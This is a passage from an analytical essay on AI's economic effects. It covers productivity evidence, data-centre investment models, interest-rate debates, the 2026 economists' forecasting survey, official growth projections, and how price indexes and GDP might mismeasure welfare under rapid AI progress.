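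Experiments consistently find that AI speeds up particular tasks, but the national effect is small, partly because a task is only part of a job. If writing code takes 30% of a programmer's time and AI halves it, she can finish about 18% more projects, or no more if the people who check her code have no spare time. Another reason is that adoption is widespread but shallow, according to a survey of American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The survey also found that measured gains are smaller than executives perceive. That gap is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), which finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors.

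Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Most have not used it at scale, and some have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it. If he is right, national productivity could rise considerably even if models don't improve, as other firms catch up with that tenth.

The statistics may also miss some gains. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians infer the output of many services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts and charges half as much for them, it will appear to produce less than it does unless the official price index captures the whole price cut.

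### Automated research inside AI companies

AI has changed work at AI companies much more than it has changed national economic statistics. Carollo and colleagues report that AI tools already seem to be speeding up research and development, including AI research, where labs use coding tools to build the next models. They cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Their examples from other fields are AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

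Such rapid progress is compatible with ordinary productivity growth, partly because the labs are small compared with the economy. If their research made up 0.2% of national output and became 50% more productive in a year, national productivity would rise by 0.1%. The BLS revision to its third-quarter estimate changed the level of productivity by about three times as much.

GDP also measures research poorly. Statisticians mostly value a company's in-house research at its cost, so a lab that makes twice as many discoveries on the same budget adds nothing extra to GDP that year. The gain appears later, if customers use the better models to produce more.

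Finally, the share of research that AI does doesn't show how much faster research has become. If AI did half of a lab's work instantly and people took as long as before over the other half, research would go at most twice as fast, or less if experiments had to wait for computers. Company figures on automated research are therefore good evidence of what AI can do but weak evidence about current growth. They matter more for future growth, because of the research feedback described earlier.

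### Data-centre investment

Spending on AI is easier to see than its benefits. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mainly from company filings and forecasts.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
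| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, so the AI boom is already larger. The AI percentages are approximate because they divide the firms' worldwide spending, including some on warehouses and offices, by one country's GDP. They also leave out smaller data-centre companies, which spent about $38 billion in 2025.

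The national accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto and colleagues approximate it by combining software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, a category that includes ordinary office computers. They also have to account for imports, because if a company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, investment rises and net exports fall by that amount, and GDP does not change. By their measure, AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but imports offset much of that contribution in some quarters.

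The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, cited by Wachter and Wachter, estimates that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in GDP over the year to the end of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points. The estimate counts spending on building data centres, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for them.

### What the spending implies about future growth

Wachter and Wachter use the same spending to infer how productive the firms expect AI to become. This method, called revealed preference, works out what people believe or want from what they buy. A profit-seeking firm buys equipment until the last machine earns only the return its investors require. If the firm suddenly wants far more machines and its cost of funds has not changed, it must believe that machines have become more productive.

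In the model, the amount of capital that firms want is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced it, which implies a capital stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the firms spend $2,452 billion in total. If productivity is multiplied by X, that money has to cover a year's wear on the old stock, the expansion, and three years' wear on the larger stock:

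620 × [0.25 + (X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × X] = 2,452

The solution is X = 2.7, meaning that the AI sector becomes 2.7 times as productive. The sector produced about 3% of national output before the jump, so this adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. This is a one-time rise in the level of GDP rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate, but it is still several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate.

The paper's higher figures require further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030.

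| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the top row follows from the investment data. The 50% figure is the value that makes the outcome most uncertain, and the paper justifies it by the wide variation in forecasts of advanced AI. Someone who thinks further jumps are unlikely could accept the whole revealed-preference argument and still expect only the extra 5%.

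Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. They assume that investors require a real return of about 8% on American shares, which pay dividends of about 1%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year. In the model, a 4% yearly chance of another jump would produce that growth in the AI sector, and the whole economy would approach the same rate only as AI came to make up nearly all of it. The result depends heavily on the 8% assumption, since a required return of 6% would imply dividend growth of only 5%. The dividend figure also leaves out the money companies pay shareholders by buying back shares, so the growth that share prices imply is probably lower.

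Managers must believe in the 2.7-fold jump for their spending to make sense. If they are too optimistic, the true jump is smaller, some of the equipment will never earn back its cost, and the estimates of extra GDP are an upper bound. Wachter and Wachter cite the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s as a precedent. Competition can also cause overbuilding. If five firms each build enough data centres to win the same market, total investment will exceed what the market can support. Firms may also expect to take revenue from existing businesses, as when an AI answer replaces a search page that carries advertisements. The model counts that revenue as new output because it holds the output of all other industries fixed.

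Other errors would make the estimate too low. Cautious managers may invest less than AI's productivity would justify, and a firm with little competition may limit capacity to keep its prices high. The calculation also leaves out any benefit that customers get beyond what they pay. The figures are an upper bound only if over-optimism and overbuilding outweigh these effects, and the investment data cannot show whether they do. Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was planned or estimated spending for 2026 and 2027, and no firm had issued formal guidance for 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the implied jump would be 2.4-fold.

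Wachter and Wachter also calculate how these prospects would affect interest rates. The standard formula uses γ for both dislike of risk and reluctance to shift consumption between years. Their model separates the two, setting the first at 3 and the second to match the γ = 1 case. The safe rate rises from 3.6% to 4.2% and the equity premium from 0.4% to 3.5%. The premium rises because shares would pay best after a jump, when people are richer and an extra dollar is worth less to them.

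The three-point rise assumes that AI has become nearly the whole economy. If the AI sector stays at 39% of output, the premium rises by only 0.6 points and the safe rate by about half a point. At 8% of output, the premium hardly changes and the safe rate rises by 0.2 points. Government bond yields might rise even less, because faster growth would make public debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter think could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points. Bond yields might therefore change little even if investors took these scenarios seriously.

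### Interest rates before the gains arrive

Central bankers have to set interest rates while AI investment is under way and most of the productivity gains are still to come. Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said on 13 November that AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). Six days later he said that spending on data centres and computing equipment was pushing up demand and inflation, and that higher productivity would ease that pressure only "in the future". He gave no date, Schneider (2026) reports in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*. Carollo and colleagues find the same pressure in the prices of memory chips, other data-centre inputs and software, which have risen enough to raise the overall inflation rate.

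Fed Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to lower inflation, which would allow lower interest rates. In November, technology executives described major productivity gains at a Fed conference he attended (Brown 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). The BLS figures partly support his view. Hourly pay rose by 4.2% over the year, but productivity rose by 2.4%, so unit labour costs rose by only 1.8%. If productivity had grown at the rate of the previous business cycle, they would have risen by about 2.7%. This helps Warsh's case only if AI caused the improvement and the improvement lasts, and most of the evidence above suggests that the larger part of it has other causes. Mihov calls it too optimistic to cut rates in the hope of an AI miracle.

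Jefferson and Warsh could both be right if their claims apply to different years. A data centre adds to demand for builders, chips and electricity as soon as work on it begins, but it holds down prices only once firms use it to produce more cheaply. If the Fed cut rates now because it expected those gains, it would add to demand before supply had grown. In November, markets instead expected the Fed to raise its rate by a quarter of a point in December, from a range of 3.75–4%.

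Expectations, the subject of the Chicago Fed's *AI, Expectations, and Optimal Interest Rates*, complicate the choice. By the earlier reasoning, the neutral rate rises if people expect AI to make them richer and falls if they fear for their jobs. Lower inflation would not necessarily bring lower real rates. If AI cut inflation by one percentage point and raised the neutral rate by the same amount, the Fed's policy rate, which includes inflation, would not change, but borrowers would pay one point more in real terms.

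## Surveys and official projections: do forecasts give AI growth too little weight?

The US Congress plans its budgets with projections in which AI adds about a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth. Economists surveyed last winter expected more. But when asked to suppose that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, they predicted growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Some of the growth models described earlier give 10% or more for AI that capable. The forecasters may know something about real economies that the models leave out, or they may be giving too little weight to an unprecedented event. Growth rates below are for total GDP, after inflation.

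### The 2026 survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The results group the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average, and respondents were paid.

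The economists are less eminent than some accounts suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, calls them "leading economists", but only two of the Nobel laureates and other famous names invited are in the final sample. Those who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this lowered the growth forecasts somewhat.

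Respondents gave a probability to each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance jobs that take a skilled person a day | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47% |
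| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance engineers | Cuts years of research to months or days | Can help in any home or factory | 14% |

The scenarios described what AI could do, counting an ability only if AI matched people on cost and reliability. Respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use it. The groups largely agreed about the technology. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%, AI experts 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%.

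They also agreed about growth in the near term. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
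| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the economists' 3.5% is below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, although the population was growing faster then. In the rapid scenario, they expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, below the 4% minimum in the numerical definition of transformative AI. The typical economist therefore thinks that machines could surpass people at most tasks without being transformative by that definition.

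The study's "2030" forecasts are averages for 2025 to 2029, while its scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Most of the growth in those forecasts would therefore happen before the machines in the rapid scenario existed. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a much better guide to what respondents think such machines would do.

Economists expect larger changes in work and wealth. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62.6% in early 2025 to 55% in 2050. Some of that decline comes from ageing, because the share falls to 59.2% even in the slow scenario. The 4.2-point difference between the scenarios is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households, who owned 71% of wealth in 2023, would own 80% in 2050, a level last seen in 1939. Median household income would still rise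 by 24%, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000, while the economy would more than double.

The survey also asked about six policies. Retraining for displaced workers had the most support among economists, at 72%, and they expected it to raise growth slightly. Only 14% of them supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Support for a universal basic income of $1,000 a month was 37% among economists and 48% among the public. Economists expected it to leave growth unchanged and to lower labour-force participation by two percentage points. The two groups forecast similar growth, so differences in their forecasts cannot explain most of their disagreement about policy.

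### How official projections treat AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, projects in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that US growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Its forecast includes a boost of 0.1 percentage points a year from AI, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, while the Trump administration expects total growth of 3.0%. After ten years, the AI boost would leave the economy about 1% larger. CBO expects generative AI to raise productivity as more firms use it, but an ageing population to slow the growth of the workforce.

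The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). It forecasts world growth of 3.1% this year and 3.4% next year. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the latest small improvement largely to investment in AI. The IMF also assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. In these short-term forecasts, AI matters mainly as spending on chips and data centres. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, has called AI's effect on jobs "a slow moving tsunami" that will affect about 40% of them, but the growth forecasts show no comparable disruption.

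For the longer term, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said in January that AI might add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth, according to AL24 News' *IMF Forecasts Steady 2026 Growth as AI Offsets Trade Headwinds*. In its latest outlook, published on 4 December, the OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 points a year to productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, gave 0.25 to 0.6 points for total factor productivity. The OECD's highest figures come from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, which covers three scenarios for adoption.

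| Source | AI's contribution per year | What it adds to |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 0.1 points | US productivity growth to 2036 |
| Dallas Fed, 2025 | 0.3 points | US productivity growth for a decade |
| IMF, January 2026 | 0.1–0.8 points | World GDP growth in the medium term |
| OECD, December 2026 | 0.2–0.6 points | Productivity growth, with wider and more intensive use |
| OECD paper on the G7 | 0.4–1.3 points | Labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries |

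The Dallas Fed figure comes from the scenario by Wynne and Derr described earlier. Unusually for central bank economists, they also drew two extreme paths for income per person, one in which AI reaches a benign singularity and income shoots upwards, and one in which AI causes human extinction and income falls to zero. They saw little evidence for giving either path much weight. The World Bank (2026) also includes faster growth from AI only in an "illustrative scenario", and expects the long slowdown in the world economy's potential growth to continue.

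Federal Reserve policymakers publish a longer-run growth projection but no separate figure for AI. Karger and colleagues compare their survey with nine other forecasts of US growth for 2025 to 2029, including the Fed's. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. Most official and private forecasts therefore match the survey's slow scenario, in which economists predict growth of 2.0%. Economists give that scenario a 39% probability, so by their estimates these forecasts are too low. AI may not explain the whole gap, since forecasters also disagree about things like immigration.

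### Probability or size?

For 2025 to 2029, the economists' medians are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting them by probability gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%

This is almost exactly their overall forecast of 2.5%, so they do seem to have taken the rapid scenario into account.

The table applies the same reasoning to show what would change the forecast for the late 2040s. The forecast is 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, which implies an average of about 2.3% across the other two scenarios. The table keeps that 2.3% fixed and varies the other inputs.

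| Probability of rapid progress | Average if rapid progress brings 3.5% growth | If it brings 5.3% | If it brings 10% | If it brings 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| 28% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 16.2% |
| 100% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 10% | 30% |

An economist who keeps the 14% probability of rapid progress but decides that such progress would bring 10% growth raises her average forecast by 0.9 points. If she instead becomes certain of rapid progress but still expects only 3.5% growth from it, her average rises by 1 point. News about AI can therefore have little effect on growth forecasts, even among people who follow it closely. In February 2026, members of a related expert panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

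Karger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by breaking down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029. About 84% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* attributes 5.2% to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that share is individual forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

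This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. He may be partly right, because each scenario covers a wide range of machine capabilities. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. That difference matters a great deal in growth models, because physical work would then continue to hold back growth. Some of the disagreement that the study attributes to economics could therefore be about how fast robotics will improve.

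### What a median leaves out

Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% chance to growth of 2.5% and a 5% chance to growth of 20%, while another is certain of 2.5%. Both have a median forecast of 2.5%, but the first has a mean of 3.4%. The survey's headline figure is the median of respondents' median forecasts. If ten of the economists raised their forecasts from 4% to 20%, that figure would not change.

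The gap between the mean and the median grows over time because growth compounds. If incomes have an 86% chance of growing by 2.3% a year for 25 years and a 14% chance of growing by 10% a year, the median outcome is an income 1.8 times today's. The mean is 3.0 times today's, the same as with steady growth of 4.5% a year. Half of that mean comes from the less likely outcome.

That mean weights every dollar equally, but the unlikely boom counts for less once we allow for γ, the curvature of utility. With γ at 1, the gamble is as good as steady growth of 3.3%, and with γ at 2, it is as good as steady growth of a little under 3%. A finance ministry would want the mean in dollars to estimate average tax revenue, but one of the lower figures is better for judging how well off people will be.

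Reporting only the median may leave out little in this survey. Respondents also gave a range for growth, and when Karger and colleagues combine the economists' ranges for the rapid scenario, they find only a 10% chance that growth exceeds 8.4% in the late 2040s. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4% chance of such growth through rapid progress. Critics who think the forecasts are too low therefore have to show that the economists' beliefs are wrong, rather than just object to the use of the median.

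The ranges are less informative about the most extreme outcomes. The researchers asked for no estimates beyond the 90th percentile, the level that a respondent thinks growth has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. They fitted a bell curve to each person's answers and capped growth at 10%, although some experts had forecast much more. If many respondents thought there was a 2% chance of 30% growth, the published results would look almost the same.

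### Reasons to think the forecasts are too low

The economists' growth forecasts are hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, output is growing 15% a year in 2030 even though AI does no physical work. The survey's rapid scenario adds robots that can work in any home or factory, yet the median economist expects 3.5% growth fifteen years after those robots arrive. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently and which contain no example of machines that could do most work.

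Economists most often justified their forecasts by pointing to slow adoption. *The silent wager* (Bales 2026), a paper from the German development bank KfW, describes how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity. Electric power was ready for the market around 1890, but productivity in US factories took off only in the 1920s, when it grew by more than 5% a year. Personal computers took more than twenty years to have a visible effect. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, the gains from AI would arrive in the mid-2040s, around the start of the survey's second period, if AI took as long as computers, and in the 2050s or later if it took as long as electricity. Bales adds that AI could be quicker than either, because it builds on computers and networks that firms already have. Slow adoption is therefore a convincing reason to expect ordinary growth up to 2030, but a weaker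 reason to expect it in the late 2040s.

Many of the forecasts are also out of date. The survey closed and CBO published its outlook in February 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The OECD's latest range is new but almost the same as the one in *Miracle or Myth?*, which assessed much weaker systems. Forecasters asked today would probably consider rapid progress more likely. Judging by the table above, though, this would make little difference to their growth forecasts unless they also changed their minds about how the resulting AI would affect output.

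Forecasters have underestimated AI before. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities by this much may also be misjudging its economic effects.

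Official forecasters also have professional reasons to be cautious. If CBO projected 5% growth and the economy grew by 2%, Congress might have committed revenue that never arrived, and CBO would get the blame. If it projects 1.8%, like most other forecasters, and growth turns out to be 5%, few people will complain about the extra tax revenue. But the economists and superforecasters in the survey had much less reason to be cautious, and their forecasts were only about half a percentage point higher than most official ones. Caution can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between official projections and 10% growth.

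### Reasons to think they are about right

Since 1870, anyone who ignored each new technology and predicted growth of about 2% a year in output per person would have been right about the long-run average. AI's abilities have repeatedly surprised forecasters, but productivity growth is still close to its postwar average, so underestimating the technology has not yet led to large errors about growth.

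Fewer than 10% of people use AI intensively at work every day, according to the OECD's December outlook, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their business around it. Economists in the survey expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 even if progress is rapid, up from about 3% in 2024.

Even with clever designs, it takes time to build the power plants, chips, data centres and robot factories that economists in the survey mentioned. If factories made a million capable robots in 2030 and doubled their production every year, they would need more than seven years to make as many robots as there are American workers. That would be enough to keep growth ordinary at first, though in this example the delay would end well before 2045.

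The survey's economists said that ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and political unrest could offset part of the gain. AI could also offset some of it if it drives people out of work. A fall in labour-force participation from 62.6% to 55% over 25 years lowers annual growth by about half a percentage point, so output per hour has to grow by about 4% a year for GDP to grow by 3.5%. This is consistent with the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, in which labour productivity grows by 4% a year. The argument assumes that people still do much of the essential work, because the loss of workers would hardly matter in a fully automated economy.

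Some of the most dramatic predictions come from AI companies, which need to attract investors and staff. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but not to assume they are false. The companies are backing their predictions with enormous investments, although this spending implies only about 5% of extra GDP by 2030. About half of the AI experts in the survey work for such companies, yet the group's median forecast for the rapid scenario is 5.3% growth, and its typical respondent gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth above 9.3%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations.

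The defence is strongest for the years before 2030, when firms will still be installing AI and learning to use it. It is weaker for the late 2040s. Construction and adoption would usually be finished by then, so economists would need a longer-lasting reason for growth to stay near 3.5%. Essential tasks that machines still cannot do could hold growth back, but the rapid scenario leaves few of them. Lasting regulation or a public refusal to use AI for some kinds of work could also keep growth low. Even if the 14% chance of rapid progress is right, a forecast of 3.5% growth in that scenario therefore seems to give fast growth too little weight.

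### What to look for by 2030

The economists' forecasts for 2030 cover several indicators that statisticians already publish or could measure.

| Indicator | Recent level | Economists' forecast for 2030 | Their forecast if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth in total factor productivity, five-year average | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
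| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 10% | 24% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 4.0% | 7.4% |

People who think the forecasts are about right should expect results close to the third column. Those who think they are too low should expect results at or beyond the last column if AI progress is rapid, but they should not rely on the five-year average for growth. The economy grew by about 2.2% in 2025, and the IMF expects 2.3% in 2026 and 2027. If the IMF is right, growth would have to average almost 5% in 2028 and 2029 to bring the five-year average to 3.3%. The growth rate in the final year or two, and whether it is still rising, would be a better guide to the 2030s.

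Growth figures will be hard to interpret without knowing what AI can do by then. If AI reaches only the slow scenario and growth is 2%, that would not be evidence about the effects of more capable AI. If AI meets the standards of the rapid scenario and growth is still about 2.5%, the case that adoption is slow becomes much stronger, though a boom could still follow as firms build and reorganise. Growth above 4% with AI at only the moderate level would show that forecasters had underestimated the effects of even fairly limited AI. The typical economist in the survey gives growth that high about a one-in-ten chance.

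Before AI's effect on growth is large enough to measure, revisions to official projections may show whether forecasters are giving it too little weight. Forecasters who weigh the evidence properly should raise their estimates about as often as they lower them, because any change they could foresee should already be in the forecast. If CBO raised its estimate from 0.1 points to 0.2 next year, 0.4 the year after and 0.7 the year after that, the steady rise would suggest that it had given AI too little weight each time.

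## Price indexes and choice experiments: measuring welfare when growth is fast

The growth forecasts described so far are all for real output, usually real GDP. Real output tracks living standards fairly closely when an economy changes slowly. AI could weaken that link by making some products almost free, creating others that nobody could buy before, and changing how long people live and whether they work. A country might then report 3% growth while life improved enormously, or 15% growth while most of its people became worse off.

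### How prices and spending shares become real output

Statisticians cannot add tonnes of wheat to hours of nursing, so they weight each product by what people spend on it. If a product accounts for 20% of spending and people buy 1% more of it, real output rises by 0.2%. The total depends heavily on which year's prices they use to set the weights.

Suppose people spend $100 a year, half on computing and half on care. Over ten years the price of computing falls by 37% a year, to a hundredth of its starting level, while the price of care and total spending stay the same. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, so computing is a poor substitute for care.

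| | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of computing | $1 | 1 cent |
| Price of a unit of care | $1 | $1 |
| Computing bought | 50 units | 909 units |
| Care bought | 50 units | 91 units |
| Computing's share of spending | 50% | 9% |

At the starting prices, the final purchases are worth $1,000, so output has risen tenfold. At the final prices, they are worth $100 and the original purchases are worth $50.50, so output has only about doubled. A base-year index uses one year's prices and gives one of these answers. A chained index, the kind the United States uses, calculates each year's growth from the prices of that year and the year before, then multiplies the results. It shows output rising 3.3-fold.

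The chained answer is correct here, because at the starting prices these consumers would have needed 3.3 times their original budget to be as well off as they are at the end. The tenfold figure comes from valuing all 909 units of computing at a dollar each, though buyers would have wanted far fewer at that price.

Chaining also gives a product less weight as it becomes cheap. In the example, growth falls from 24% in the first year to less than 5% in the tenth, even though computing improves at a constant pace. Another hundredfold fall in the price of computing would add only 19% to output in total. Even unlimited free computing could never raise output above four times its starting level, because care holds it back, as in the weak-links argument.

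Going back to fixed weights would make things worse. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. With last year's prices as weights, the economy would appear to have grown enormously, even though the only change was that people near a beach could drink free juice.

### Goods that did not exist before

A price index compares what the same product costs on two dates, so it cannot account for a product that was not for sale on the first date. The textbook remedy is to estimate a reservation price, the price at which demand for the product would have been zero, and to treat the product's arrival as a fall from that price to the actual one. Since nobody observes reservation prices, official statistics mostly leave out the gain from new products.

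Measured real output can even fall when people become better off. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) describe a person who used to buy a camera and a simple phone and now buys a smartphone that does both jobs. If the camera cost $200 and either phone costs $300, her spending falls from $500 to $300. She has lost nothing and saved $200, but unless statisticians adjust for the smartphone's extra quality, measured real output falls by $200. The United States began making such adjustments for phones only in 2018.

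Good surveys of what new products are worth to people could fix this in principle, but Trammell argues that a deeper problem would remain. A chained index is reliable only if everyone has the same tastes and spends the same proportions of their income on each product whether rich or poor. This condition fails in practice, since poor people spend a much larger share of their income on food. Measured output therefore depends on the order in which changes happen as well as on what people end up with.

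Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. People soon have about as much food as they want, so they spend a growing share of their income on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Real GDP ends up lower than it would have been without the invention, even though people have the same amount of food, plus music. If the musicians then stopped playing, GDP would fall further, even though people would have exactly as much food as if quartets had never been invented.

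In a related model, every product eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already have. Consumers then spend their money on newer products that are still scarce, such as new books. Output of each product eventually explodes, but by then the product has almost no weight in the index, so measured growth stays constant. Trammell suspects that something like this helps explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. In an earlier post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) infers that AI could bring slower GDP growth even as the economy's capacity to produce grows far faster than before.

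GDP is still useful. Life is generally better in countries with a higher GDP, and in later decades within the same country. But we can't use either fact to determine which of two possible versions of 2046 would be better, which is the comparison people make when they argue about AI.

The argument depends on new products growing more slowly than old ones, and the history of computer chips shows that they don't always. Trammell offers two reasons why new products might grow more slowly. Researchers have to divide their time among more products, and makers of a new product often cut its cost through experience, which builds up slowly while the product is expensive and sells little. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody knows how strong either effect would be if machines did the research.

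Trammell's own forecast is accordingly vague. If robots could copy themselves as fast as some octopuses breed, about 250,000-fold a year, growth would be at least a million times faster than today. Trammell treats that as a natural central case for a fully automated economy, but also gives about even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, partly because something in fixed supply might hold it back. Such a wide range reflects the weakness of real GDP as a measure more than it reflects what life would be like. For the same reason, forecasters who disagree about whether growth will reach 5% or 30% may be imagining much the same future with different new products in it.

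### Would official statistics register transformative AI?

Two measures of the same thing can differ widely, and AI is already an example. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the output of the American AI sector by converting the electricity used by data centres into hours of chip time and valuing those hours at rental prices. By this method, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025.

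They then adjust for quality, using the lowest price for a given level of performance on standard tests. The price per word fell by about 97% a year, but answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the cost of a given quality of output fell by about 94% a year. For the half of computing that they assume goes into developing new models, they use estimates of how quickly training methods improve. With both adjustments, the sector's output grew by more than 2,000% in both 2024 and 2025.

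Hardly any of this shows up in GDP. Companies buy much of the AI as an input to other products, and GDP counts only the final products. Prices fall almost as fast as quantities rise, which keeps revenue modest. Statistical agencies also adjust for quality cautiously. Korinek and McKelvey note that yearly price falls of 20% to 30% count as outliers in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors.

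Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if all the improvement had passed directly into final products. They offer these figures as an upper bound, and the truth is probably far below it, because a model that costs a sixteenth as much for the same test score does not make its users sixteen times as productive. Their "AI GDP" for 2025 is $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about the size of the whole American economy, but $250 billion at the prices people actually paid. The gap has the same cause as the tenfold rise in the computing example.

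Korinek and McKelvey accept that today's measurement errors are too small to change the headline numbers much. Earlier research reached the same conclusion about the internet. They expect AI to be different eventually, because it may replace people's time instead of depending on it. Buyers would then compare its price with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's model. The price might fall more slowly, and growth that had gone unmeasured could appear in GDP quite suddenly.

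Diane Coyle, a specialist in economic statistics at Cambridge, and her colleague John Lourenze Poquiz worry more about the years before that. They argue in *Making AI Count* (2025) that measured output can fall while people become better off. If a chatbot handles medical questions that used to need an appointment, patients may do just as well with fewer paid transactions. Hulten and Nakamura call such progress "output-saving" in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (2017). Mismeasurement is especially likely in public services, because statisticians often value them at cost. A school that used AI to teach the same pupils better with fewer staff could appear to produce less.

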